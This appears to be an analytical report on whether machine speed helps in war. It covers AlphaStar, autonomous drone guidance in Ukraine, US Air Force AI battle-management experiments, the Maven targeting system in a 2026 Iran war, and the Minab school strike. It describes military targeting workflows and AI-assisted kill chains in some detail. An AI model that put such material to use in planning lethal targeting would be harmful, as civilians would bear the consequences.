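Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, examined whether speed explained AlphaStar's wins. In the second game, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions a minute and MaNa averaged 270. But MaNa's busiest moments came early in the game and were mostly spent switching between workers and a building, while AlphaStar's came in battle. In each of its wins, AlphaStar's rate in combat peaked at nearly 500 actions a minute or more, whereas professionals in other matches usually peaked at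 200 to 350. AlphaStar could also see the whole map without moving the game's camera. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar had probably won through speed, though the comparison was harder than many critics assumed.

DeepMind then built a more restricted version, which Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. It was limited to 22 distinct actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute, although they warn that such counts do not convert neatly into the game's own measure. The program had to move a camera, and it chose in advance when to look at the game again, on average about a third of a second later. It still rated above 99.8 per cent of roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server.

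In a simplified experiment, Vinyals and colleagues also varied the cap on the program's speed. Much lower caps made the program worse, as expected, but so did raising the cap. They suggest that a faster program may spend its effort perfecting its control of individual units instead of learning a wider range of strategies. If so, relying on speed can hinder learning to plan.

AlphaStar is good evidence that a machine can plan well enough to beat nearly everyone at StarCraft without a large advantage in speed. However, a StarCraft game lasts about ten minutes and has complete rules and an undisputed winner. The program learned from 971,000 human games before practising against copies of itself. Its opponents on the server did not know who they were playing, and Vinyals and colleagues note that their test did not directly measure how well it would do against people who could study it over repeated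 games. In January 2019, MaNa beat a version with a restricted camera by exploiting an obvious flaw in how it managed its units.

### Drones in Ukraine

Ukraine provides much more evidence from combat, but automation there often helps mainly by letting drones fly without a radio link. The pilot of a first-person-view drone steers by live video. The link tends to fail near the end of the attack, when the drone drops behind trees or buildings and gets close to the target's jammer. With terminal guidance, the pilot chooses a vehicle and marks it on the screen while the picture is still clear. Software on the drone then follows that part of the image and steers towards it for the last few hundred metres.

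A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 300 metres in about eleven seconds. A trained pilot could steer it for that long if the video feed held. Both armies also use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot block, so the pilot stays in control until impact. If a cable can solve the same problem, the guidance software is valuable mainly because it runs on the drone and needs no radio link, rather than because it reacts faster than a pilot.

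Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. An army would need one or two drones per hit instead of five to ten. The estimate does not come from a controlled trial, and the units that receive new equipment first may also have the best pilots.

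The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute in London reported in early 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets, so 20 to 40 per cent succeeded. A hit rate of 70 to 80 per cent is roughly two to four times that, while Bondar's own baseline implies an improvement of about four to eight times. Watling and Reynolds also found that most drones that struck armoured vehicles did not destroy them outright, so hit rates overstate the military effect.

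Terminal guidance can fail when smoke or trees hide the marked object, or when something similar appears beside it. It also can't correct the pilot's mistake if the pilot marks the wrong object, such as a wooden dummy, and better tracking then makes the drone more likely to hit the dummy.

Speed matters more for interceptor drones, which Ukraine uses against Russia's Shahed attack drones. A Shahed flies at about 180 kilometres an hour. An interceptor chasing it from behind at 300 kilometres an hour closes the last 300 metres in nine seconds, which is enough time for a skilled pilot. If the two meet head-on, the same gap closes in a little over two seconds. Merops, an American interceptor that Ukrainian forces have used, can steer with AI when jamming disrupts satellite navigation and communications. Announcements about interceptors often give the number of drones brought down, but calculating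 a hit rate also requires the number of interceptors launched.

### Battle management

Battle managers direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. In a series of two-week experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), the US Air Force has tested whether software can speed up their work. Six companies and an Air Force team built tools, and military crews worked on simulated problems with and without them.

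In DASH 2, held in July 2025, the task was to choose the best weapon for a target that someone had already identified. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the project, describes the results in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. In DASH 3, that September, crews and software drew up courses of action for problems such as an airstrike or a disabled navy ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the official results. A larger experiment, MASH, followed in May 2026. It linked three tools that identified possible threats, matched them with weapons or other means, and produced courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* gives early results.

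| Experiment | People alone | With software | Share of options that were usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2 | 16 minutes, 3 options | 8 seconds, 10 options | Software about as accurate as people |
| DASH 3 | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | People 48%, best tool 97% |
| MASH | 50–60 minutes for one task | Five or six tasks in the same time | Analysis still under way at the time of the report |

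Officials gave different figures for DASH 2. Claude's times imply that the software was 120 times faster, while Colonel John Ohlund, the project's director, said it was sixteen times faster, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. By Claude's count, the software produced about three times as many options as the crews. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, gives a figure of thirty times as many. The officials may have been describing different tools or stages of the task. They all agree that the software was much faster, but the exact ratio is unreliable.

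Producing more options is not always useful. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent five seconds on each solution would need 25 minutes to read those for a single problem, longer than the crews took to do the job themselves. The tools ranked their suggestions, so an officer could read only the top few, but then the quality of the ranking matters more than the number of options.

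Some suggestions were also unusable. Claude described software that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. One company's recommendations were valid about 70 per cent of the time. Ohlund predicted that a single fix would have raised this above 90 per cent, but that figure is not a test result.

DASH 3 produced the most striking result because software beat people on quality as well as speed. But the result compares the best of several tools with typical human performance, and the Air Force's account gives no score for the best crew or the average tool. Ohlund gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately set problems outside the crews' normal training. Most participants knew air operations but also had to plan with ships, satellites and cyber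 weapons, and one had only two years' training. The crews worked under time pressure with unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data.

Both sides received about 20 pages of guidance and weapons statistics. Unlike the software, people forgot or misremembered some of it. The company whose tool scored 97 per cent had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so the tool could use them. DASH 3 is therefore good evidence that software can apply a large body of clean, unfamiliar data under pressure, but weaker evidence of how it would perform in a real headquarters, where reports conflict and nobody has time to tidy them. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that producing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

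MASH suggests that automation speeds up a whole task much less than it speeds up single steps. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said that a task had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour, and that the tool let them finish five or six in that time. That works out to about ten minutes per task, whereas software in earlier experiments had needed only seconds for single steps. Although this is one participant's account, the fivefold gain is a more useful guide than a hundredfold gain for a single step because it covers the whole job.

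A later DASH experiment changed the rules of engagement during the simulation. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Ohlund describes a move towards ambiguous problems with "no perfect answer". The article gives no figures for speed or validity.

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), a research system that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models, wrote battle plans within seconds. Goecks and Waytowich gave it excerpts from military doctrine, asked for plans to move 16 units across a river and defeat 17 enemy units, and tested the plans in a modified version of StarCraft II. The score rose by ten points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and fell by ten for each retreat over a bridge and each friendly unit lost. The best version of COA-GPT scored 3.4 per cent below a human expert on average, and it lost more friendly units.

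That small gap is hard to interpret for two reasons. The human expert could give new orders throughout the battle, while COA-GPT gave each unit one order at the start, which may explain its heavier losses. But some versions of COA-GPT received human advice that gave away part of the tactical answer, including an instruction to send both aviation units against the enemy's aircraft.

The enemy also followed a script, defending fixed positions and flying a fixed patrol. The article *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, which uses COA-GPT as its case study, cites Clausewitz's point that each side in a war reacts to the other, so nobody can predict the effects of an action with certainty. Goecks and Waytowich themselves wanted future simulations to include an enemy commander with intentions and a strategy.

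Newer systems test a plan before offering it. In *IFPV* (2026), several AI agents write a plan together, and a simulated opponent then looks for its weaknesses. Mission success was 19.4 per cent higher than with a language model that wrote its plan in a single step. This result does not show how the system would compare with a human staff.

In all these experiments, someone had already defined the problem for the software. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested the earlier step, in which a staff reads the orders and intelligence to work out what the problem is. Experts wrote ten fictional crises and 1,257 requirements for a good analysis, and twenty language models wrote briefs on them. The best model met 62 per cent of the requirements. Across the main test, models met 58 per cent of the requirements for points that a single document stated outright and 33 per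 cent of those for judgements they had to infer. About six in ten of the failures were omissions.

The scores show that a fast plan can rest on an incomplete account of the problem. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not test human staffs on the same crises, so we don't know whether people would do better. An omission is also harder for a hurried officer to notice than an error such as choosing an infrared weapon in cloud, because an omission leaves no wrong sentence to find.

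Claims about such tools in actual combat are harder to assess. The claim in the title of Seck (2026), *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*, comes from Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of US Air Force special operations, who was describing a tool used in that year's campaign against Iran. A commander is well placed to see whether a tool is useful, but working out how many aircraft it saved would require estimating how many the force would have lost without it.

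### Conditions behind the successes

Machine speed has helped most clearly in tasks with little time to respond, a measurable goal, a bounded area and a result that people can see immediately. Defending a ship on the open ocean against an approaching missile meets all four conditions. Battle planning meets fewer of them, because a plan that an expert judges valid can still fail against a real enemy.

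Decoys weaken the advantage of machine speed because they distort the measurements the machine relies on. In 1991, chaff meant to fool a missile also drew fire from a friendly gun. Telling real threats from false ones remains difficult. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reported that the Pentagon was still seeking AI that could reduce confusion in missile defence.

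An automated defence with the same error rate is less useful when civilians are nearby. Suppose that software mistakes one airliner in 10,000 for a missile. On an empty ocean, this does no harm. If 500 airliners a day pass over a busy strait, it produces a false alarm about every 20 days, or 18 a year. A ship there might face one real attack in that year, so nearly all the alarms would be false. Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, and the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988, although in that case the crew decided to fire.

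In DASH 3, unfamiliar conditions hurt the crews more than they hurt the best software, because the briefing contained facts that the crews had never learned. The software's advantage is likely to shrink when the briefing also lacks the relevant fact, such as the presence of a new enemy jammer or a civilian convoy that nobody has reported.

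## How does faster targeting change command?

Faster targeting lets a small staff handle far more targets, but someone still has to approve each one. Approval then takes a larger share of the time, which gives commanders a reason to shorten it, delegate it or drop it. Most of the evidence comes from Maven Smart System, software that helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days in 2026. Those strikes heavily damaged Iran's armed forces, but the war was still going on in late November.

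### What Maven does and who decides

Maven is a decision-support system that grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Its main contractor is Palantir, an American data company. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven combines drone video, radar, intercepted signals and other sources on one map. In 2024 the version at CENTCOM, the US command responsible for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources.

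That explainer and Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describe how the work divides along the kill chain:

| Step | What Maven does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Searches satellite images and drone video and draws a box around possible targets | Check the labels |
| Fix and track | Shows data from different sensors on one map | Establish what the object is and whether they may lawfully attack it |
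| Target | Ranks available weapons by time, distance and fuel, and passes requests up the chain of command | Choose a weapon and approve the strike |
| Engage | Carries the order to the unit | Carry out the strike |
| Assess | Displays new images and stores damage reports | Judge the damage |

An officer can go from a detection on a video feed to a strike order without leaving the screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving each detection from one to the next by hand.

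Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026). In a statement that appears in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, said that people would always decide what to shoot and when, while AI turned hours or days of work into seconds.

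The final decision is only a small part of the work, though. According to Defense One, intelligence staff planning a campaign build a database of thousands of possible targets and a list of places that forces must not strike, such as schools. A specialist matches weapons to targets, a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences, and other staff turn the result into a war plan and then orders. As Maven takes over more of this preparation, the commander's approval depends on more work that people have checked but not done themselves.

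Accounts differ on how far the language models inside Maven shape these choices. Defense One describes Anthropic's Claude, which Maven used in the early part of the war, as an interface that coordinates other modules and does not recommend targets. A former Maven technology chief cited by CSIS said that language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. If officers use them that way, the software contributes to judgements about what the enemy intends as well as to the search for launchers.

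### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps refined Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practised the whole targeting process, starting with simple simulations and ending with live fire at practice targets. In the best-known comparison involving Maven, Probasco reports that the corps matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, widely considered the most efficient in US history, with about 20 people, whereas the 2003 cell had more than 2,000. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a follow-up study, dates the result to 2022.

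The hundredfold gain therefore comes from using fewer people. Performance was the same, so the comparison gives no reason to think that the corps struck targets a hundred times faster. If both cells handled 100 targets a day, for example, output per person would have risen from one target every 20 days to five a day, but the daily total would be unchanged, and each target might have taken just as long.

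The hundredfold saving is rough even as a staffing figure. Probasco does not say which measure of performance the two cells shared, and the comparison is between an exercise and a war. The 20 are people in the corps' own cell, while the 2,000 are staff from whom the earlier cell "benefitted", which could include people outside it. If collecting data took 97 per cent of an analyst's time, as Cukor estimated, removing that work entirely would make each analyst about 33 times as productive. The rest of the saving would have to come from elsewhere, such as software that searches images or a difference in who was counted.

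An armed force can use such a saving to shrink its staff or to handle more targets. US Army leaders want firing units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates roughly 80,000 in 2026, based on Palantir's statement that the number doubles every six months. These users do many kinds of work, but the growth suggests that commands want to do more with Maven as well as save staff.

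GZERO Media (2026) reported the journalist Katrina Manson's claim that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them. CSIS also cites a fivefold gain, but its figure comes from an anonymous official in Manson's book, so both claims may have the same source.

### The pace of the war in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Senior US officials said that Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them, according to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The published totals show how the pace changed:

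| Date | Targets struck so far | Average per day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000+ | 1,000 |
| First 48 hours | 1,250+ | 250 |
| 11 March | 5,500+ | About 450 |
| 28 March | 11,000+ | About 320 |
| 6 April | 13,000+ | About 220 |

Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) quotes the first figure from the Washington Post. The second is from WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*, and the third is from Cooper's statement. The last two are from CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) and its April update. All five totals are minimums, so the daily averages are approximate.

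The peak on the first day suggests that planners had prepared most of those targets before the war, when they had time to study each one. According to the news site LatestLY, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were dynamic, meaning they emerged during the fighting. Saving minutes in the kill chain mattered most for these targets, roughly a third of the total. For the rest, software probably helped mainly by letting staff prepare more targets.

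CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but gives no earlier total. The number of aircraft and missiles within range also affects how many targets a force can hit in a day.

Processing capacity probably did not limit the campaign after the first day. US forces struck an average of about 340 targets a day, or 7 per cent of the 5,000 a day that Manson says Maven could process. Reviewers rejecting bad candidates would explain some of the gap, and limits on aircraft, weapons and worthwhile targets could explain more. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that planning a day's air sorties still takes 72 hours. They think AI could shorten this, but much of the data it needs sits in individual units' own slides and spreadsheets. They also warn that artillery units with faster targeting will soon run out of ammunition unless resupply speeds up too.

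Speed can help more directly when there is no strike to approve. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who credited an AI tool with saving aircraft over Iran, said it cut the time to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* cites this as evidence that AI's advantages went beyond targeting. A crew can act on a warning at once, so the people in danger benefit from nearly all the time saved.

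### When approval becomes the bottleneck

In a hypothetical example, a staff needs 60 minutes to strike a missile launcher: 40 to find and identify it, 10 to approve the strike and 10 to carry it out. If software cuts finding and identifying the launcher to one minute, the cycle takes 21 minutes. That step is 40 times faster, but the whole cycle is only about three times faster. Approval still takes 10 minutes, but its share of the total rises from 17 per cent to 48 per cent.

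Approval now looks like an obstacle, even though nothing about it has changed. Cutting it from ten minutes to one would have shortened the old cycle by 15 per cent, but it shortens the new one by 43 per cent, from 21 minutes to 12. Better software for finding targets can save at most one more minute. If the ten minutes of the strike are mostly a missile's flight time, an officer ordered to speed up the cycle can save much time only by shortening approval.

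A higher volume of targets also leaves less time to review each one. Suppose 1,000 possible targets arrive each day and 20 reviewers each work a 12-hour shift. Their combined 240 hours provide 14.4 minutes of one reviewer's time per target, with no allowance for meals or briefings. If two reviewers must examine each target, they have 7.2 minutes each. If instead one reviewer examines each target but 100 difficult ones need an hour apiece, the other 900 get just over nine minutes each. At 5,000 targets a day, the average with one reviewer per target falls to less than three minutes.

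Fourteen minutes may be enough to confirm that a vehicle in the desert is a missile launcher, but it is a short time to discover that a building's use has changed since someone entered it in a database. According to Defense One, the US strike on a girls' school in Minab involved this kind of outdated entry.

If each target needs 20 minutes, the reviewers can clear only 720 a day, and after a week nearly 2,000 are waiting. The commander can add reviewers, accept fewer targets, spend less time on each, or let software approve some categories under rules that people write in advance, much as Aegis crews do for incoming missiles. Even giving each of the 1,000 targets a full hour would take only 84 reviewers, a small fraction of the 2,000 people who supported the 2003 cell.

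Faster targeting therefore creates pressure to shorten approval, but doesn't make it necessary. In the example, the staff could triple the approval time to 30 minutes and still finish in 41 minutes, about a third less than the original 60. Automation can also make careful approval possible where it wasn't before. If the launcher drives away after 30 minutes, the old cycle would always miss it, while the new one leaves up to 19 minutes to decide. The pressure to shorten approval is strongest when targets move or when leaders judge a staff by its number of strikes.

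Observers of the Iran war think that targets are being checked less well. Manson told GZERO Media that the ability to verify targets was eroding. In an interview for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state now at the Carnegie Endowment, says that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review each target. Neither gives a measured review time. More time would help only if reviewers used it to question the machine's advice. Research on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, suggests that they might not always do so.

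### Smaller staffs, longer reach

A targeting cell of 20 is easier to hide and move than one of 2,000, and it loses less time passing work between offices. But fewer people see each target, and the commander has fewer specialists to call on if the software fails.

Commanders should also have a more current picture of the battle. At a forum that Breaking Defense covered, Lieutenant General Michael Groen, then director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, recalled briefing commanders with slides from the day before that no longer matched what the enemy was doing. He said units under fire sometimes had to wait while a headquarters worked out how to support them.

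A live map lets a general follow a battle down to a single truck, which makes it easier to meddle in subordinates' decisions. British officers call such meddling the "long screwdriver". In 2015, Payne doubted that it did as much harm as they claimed, because senior commanders have little attention to spare. He suspected that subordinates often held back for fear of being monitored. The figures from Iran support his point about attention, since a commander who spent two minutes on each of 340 daily strikes would need more than 11 hours. However, software could select the ten most politically sensitive strikes for the commander, which would make selective meddling much easier.

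Payne expected autonomous weapons to move authority in the other direction, away from commanders. Under mission command, superiors state the aim and subordinates choose how to reach it. Machines too fast for a commander to control would make those choices themselves. Payne added that a commander's instructions could not cover everything beforehand, because people often learn how much they will sacrifice for a goal only as events unfold. For example, a commander might order a machine to hold a bridge and realise only during the fighting that holding it is not worth destroying the hospital next to it. Pausing for guidance would help, but it would slow the machine down.

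One reply is that mission command itself began as a response to faster battles. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, traces it to the nineteenth-century Prussian army, whose generals delegated because new technology had made distances too long and movement too fast for them to direct a battle from the centre. On this view, AI is another reason to delegate, and Western armies with a tradition of trusting junior leaders may be well placed to use it.

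The Prussian precedent shows that delegation to people can work at speed, but delegation to software needs separate evidence. In a situation nobody had foreseen, a lieutenant could use shared training and experience to consider what the general would want. An autonomous weapon depends on what people have specified or what it has learned from data, and either may fail in a new situation.

According to the article, AI could shift authority either towards headquarters or towards smaller units. A near-complete picture of the battle may tempt headquarters to control every action, and the French Army has found that centralising digital tools can discourage initiative. Jamming and cyberattacks, however, favour small units that carry their own AI and can work without a link to headquarters. The article therefore recommends adjusting central control during an operation. For instance, a commander might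 coordinate the opening strikes closely, then hand decisions back to units as the fighting becomes less predictable.

Maven poses a different problem from Payne's autonomous weapons, because a person still approves each strike. The risk is that targeting moves faster than the commander can understand it. In a single afternoon, a staff could approve a hundred individually reasonable strikes that together destroy the bridges its own army needs the following week. A named person would have approved each strike without anyone having considered their combined effect.

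This risk remains even with a common display. An article from the Modern War Institute distinguishes knowing what is happening from agreeing on what it means and how to respond. Two headquarters might both see a column of trucks leaving a town but disagree about whether it is retreating or trying to encircle their forces. AI can widen such disagreements by filtering and weighting information, and faster action leaves less time to discover them.

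NATO will have to manage this among many national forces. On 25 March 2025 it bought its own version of Maven for Allied Command Operations, which runs its military operations. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) calls the purchase one of the fastest in the alliance's history, taking six months from requirement to acquisition. *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025) reports that staff in Norway were learning to use it in exercises in August 2025. The system was already running at two of NATO's main headquarters, in Belgium and the Netherlands, when Vice Admiral Morley said "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us", Janes reported.

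### Did more strikes achieve the war aims?

According to the DoD Inspector General's report to Congress, *Operation Epic Fury* (2026), US defence secretary Pete Hegseth said the operation aimed to destroy Iran's offensive missiles, missile production, navy and other security infrastructure, and to ensure that Iran never has nuclear weapons. Counting strikes helps measure progress against targets that bombs can destroy, but it is much less useful for judging the nuclear aim, which depends on what future Iranian governments choose to do.

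The US military itself reported severe damage. Caine said the strikes had destroyed about 80 per cent of Iran's air defences, according to Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026). He had already reported on 10 March that Iran's ballistic missile attacks were down by 90 per cent and its drone attacks by 83 per cent. Cooper later said the United States had met its military objectives in less than forty days.

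The 90 per cent fall in Iran's missile attacks was a poor measure of how many weapons it had left. About a month into the war, US sources told Reuters that the strikes had destroyed a third of Iran's arsenal and had probably damaged, destroyed or buried another third (Sullivan, 2026, *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*). Attacks may have fallen more sharply than the arsenal because Iran was saving missiles or could not reach its launchers.

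The political results were weaker still. The two sides reached a ceasefire on 7 April and signed a memorandum of understanding on 17 June, but by the end of June talks had stalled and hostilities continued. The DoD Inspector General estimated the cost by then at $33.4 billion, excluding infrastructure repairs. *After six months of war in Iran* (Scripps News, 2026) reported that there was still no way out of the war in sight. In late November O'Connor reported that Iran was still striking US forces in the region and that the Strait of Hormuz was effectively blockaded.

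The United States had meanwhile begun to run short of targets. On 11 March, when US forces had struck about 5,500 targets, President Trump reportedly said that there was "practically nothing left to target". US forces struck roughly 7,500 more over the next four weeks. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Software can lengthen such a list by finding new objects or including less important ones, but the added targets bring a settlement closer only if they matter to the other side.

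Feldstein thinks leaders confused speed and scale with victory. Defense One, borrowing a phrase from Shashank Joshi of The Economist, argues that the campaign had operational excellence but no "causal mechanism" linking targets to war aims. For example, destroying anti-ship missiles might reduce attacks on tankers, which might open the strait and leave the Iranian government with less to bargain with. Targeting software can help with the first link in that chain and measure it, but the later links depend on how shipping companies, insurers and Iranian leaders respond.

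The poor outcome does not prove that faster targeting did harm. A slower campaign might have destroyed fewer missiles and still produced no settlement, and the United States fought long, indecisive wars before it had Maven. No one can tell from the total of 13,000 which strikes reduced Iran's ability or willingness to fight. Finding out would require following groups of targets over time, for example by checking whether attacks on tankers fell after strikes on anti-ship missile sites and stayed down once Iran had time to repair the sites.

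## What does the Minab school strike show about human approval?

On the first morning of the Iran war, US missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Admiral Cooper has said that a person always makes the final decision on a strike, and no public evidence suggests that this one was an exception. Human approval did not protect the school because the target file described the building as part of a naval base, and the checks that should have corrected the file all failed to do so. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, and whether AI recommended the site is still in dispute.

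### The strike and the death toll

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard navy base, according to Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). The building had once belonged to the base. *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the strike, reports that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up, the watchtowers came down, and the school gained three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls.

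On 28 February 2026, between about 10:00 and 10:45, three missiles struck in quick succession while 170 to 264 pupils were at the school. After the first, the principal reportedly moved children to a prayer room and phoned their parents to collect them, but the second missile hit that room.

The physical evidence strongly suggests that the United States hit the school. Video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the neighbouring base that day, fragments match that missile, and no other country in the war is known to use it. President Trump at first blamed Iran, but by 11 March a preliminary US military inquiry had found the United States responsible, according to a New York Times report cited by Human Rights Watch (2026). Amnesty International found that guided weapons had directly hit the school and 12 structures in the base, which suggests that someone had selected each building and makes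 a stray missile unlikely.

Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. Amnesty counted 156, including more than 120 children, and a UN mission counted 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media gave higher but inconsistent figures, including at least 175 people and, in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 168 children and 14 teachers. Livingstone gives 168 as the total death toll, so some accounts may have confused the number of children killed with the total. An internet shutdown in Iran also made it harder for outside investigators to reach witnesses.

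### How a school stayed on the target list

The base was a deliberate target, chosen long before the war. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that it probably came from a list the United States had compiled over decades. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still labelled the school as part of the base, and officers at CENTCOM reportedly used that label to set the missile's coordinates without checking it against current images.

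Officials disagree about what the building was supposed to be. One person told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it was on the list as a factory. Another said there was an arms depot nearby but did not know whether US forces had confused the two.

There seem to have been at least two warnings. According to The Decoder, an analyst had written a note about changes at the site, but the targeting staff missed it because their computer systems were not connected. CNN's sources, cited by The New Arab, said that the software for developing targets displayed alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored these alerts for "expediency".

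| Check | What it should have done | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|---|
| Database upkeep | Record that the school had left the base | The old label remained |
| Analyst's note | Tell targeting staff about the changes | The note did not reach them |
| Automatic alerts | Make staff re-verify old intelligence | Staff ignored them |
| Target development | Compare the label with current sources | Officers relied on the label |
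| Legal review | Confirm that the target was lawful | Any lawyer using the same label would have missed the error |
| Final review, 24 to 48 hours before | Spot anomalies and request a computer comparison of images | Unclear whether anyone asked |
| Reassessment between missiles | Stop if the first hit revealed civilians | Unknown |

Satellite images and video establish the site's history and the weapon. Most of the right-hand column rests on unnamed officials.

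Counting the checks also overstates the protection they gave. Suppose three reviewers each use a separate source and each miss one wrong label in five. All three would miss the same wrong label less than 1 per cent of the time. If they all read the same database entry, the second and third reviews add almost no protection.

### Did AI recommend the school?

The original mistake predates the software, because the school had its own wall by 2016, a year before Project Maven began. But AI could still have repeated the mistake or made it more convincing.

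In March, Albergotti's sources blamed people. They said the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, and that software might well have caught this error, since an ordinary internet search turned up the school. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a person had made the final decision.

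These accounts may be compatible, because "recommended" could describe several things that Maven does. It might have displayed an existing entry from the target list, ranked it above others or matched a weapon to it. In those cases the error came from the DIA's label. Or Maven might have picked out the building in satellite images by itself, which would be a separate software error.

Just Security argues that if Maven took in the old label without checking it, the software may have made the mistake look like the result of confident analysis. An officer who sees a target already ranked and matched with a missile could easily assume that somebody has verified it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI can amplify existing failures even when it did not create them.

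It is not publicly known what the approving officer saw, which matters as much as what Maven did. If the officer saw only a label and coordinates, nothing would have looked wrong, but a recent photograph beside one from 2012 would have shown the new wall and entrances. Albergotti's sources called the changes subtle and thought that reviewers who did not compare images had little reason for doubt. Just Security is more critical, arguing that the sports field and bright walls were strong signs of a school and that commercial satellite images showed the conversion.

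Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-supported decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). If the approving officer saw only the label, the Minab strike supports that concern whichever account of Maven is right.

### Old data, too little time or too few people

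Bloomberg reported in September that an unreleased Pentagon review pointed to outdated imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. These problems could have combined to cause the strike, but each calls for a different remedy.

One explanation is that the old data would have misled people at any speed. In 1999, for example, US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly after relying on an outdated map. This explains why the file was wrong, but it is a weaker explanation of why nobody corrected it, given that the school had been online for years.

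Staff may also have had too little time per target. The strike came on the first day, when the pace was highest, and ignoring alerts for "expediency" is consistent with being in a hurry. But the school was a fixed building that analysts could have checked on any day in the previous decade. The United States and Israel also chose when to attack, and this target would not have escaped if they had spent another day checking it.

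The third is that too few people were available to check. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, The Intercept (2026) reported in July. An inspector general's report, covered in May by The Intercept (2026), found that the Pentagon had not fully achieved any objective of its 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm. But the label was already wrong when the centre had 40 staff, so the cuts can explain only why nobody caught the error later. Current and former staff told ProPublica it was impossible to know whether a stronger team would have prevented the harm.

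The Pentagon could find out more from its own records and a fairly simple experiment. Investigators could mix the original file with correct ones and give experienced reviewers who had not heard of Minab an hour to check each file without Maven. If most reviewers still approved the school, the old data would be enough to explain the approval. If they rejected it with an hour but approved it with three minutes, lack of time would matter more.

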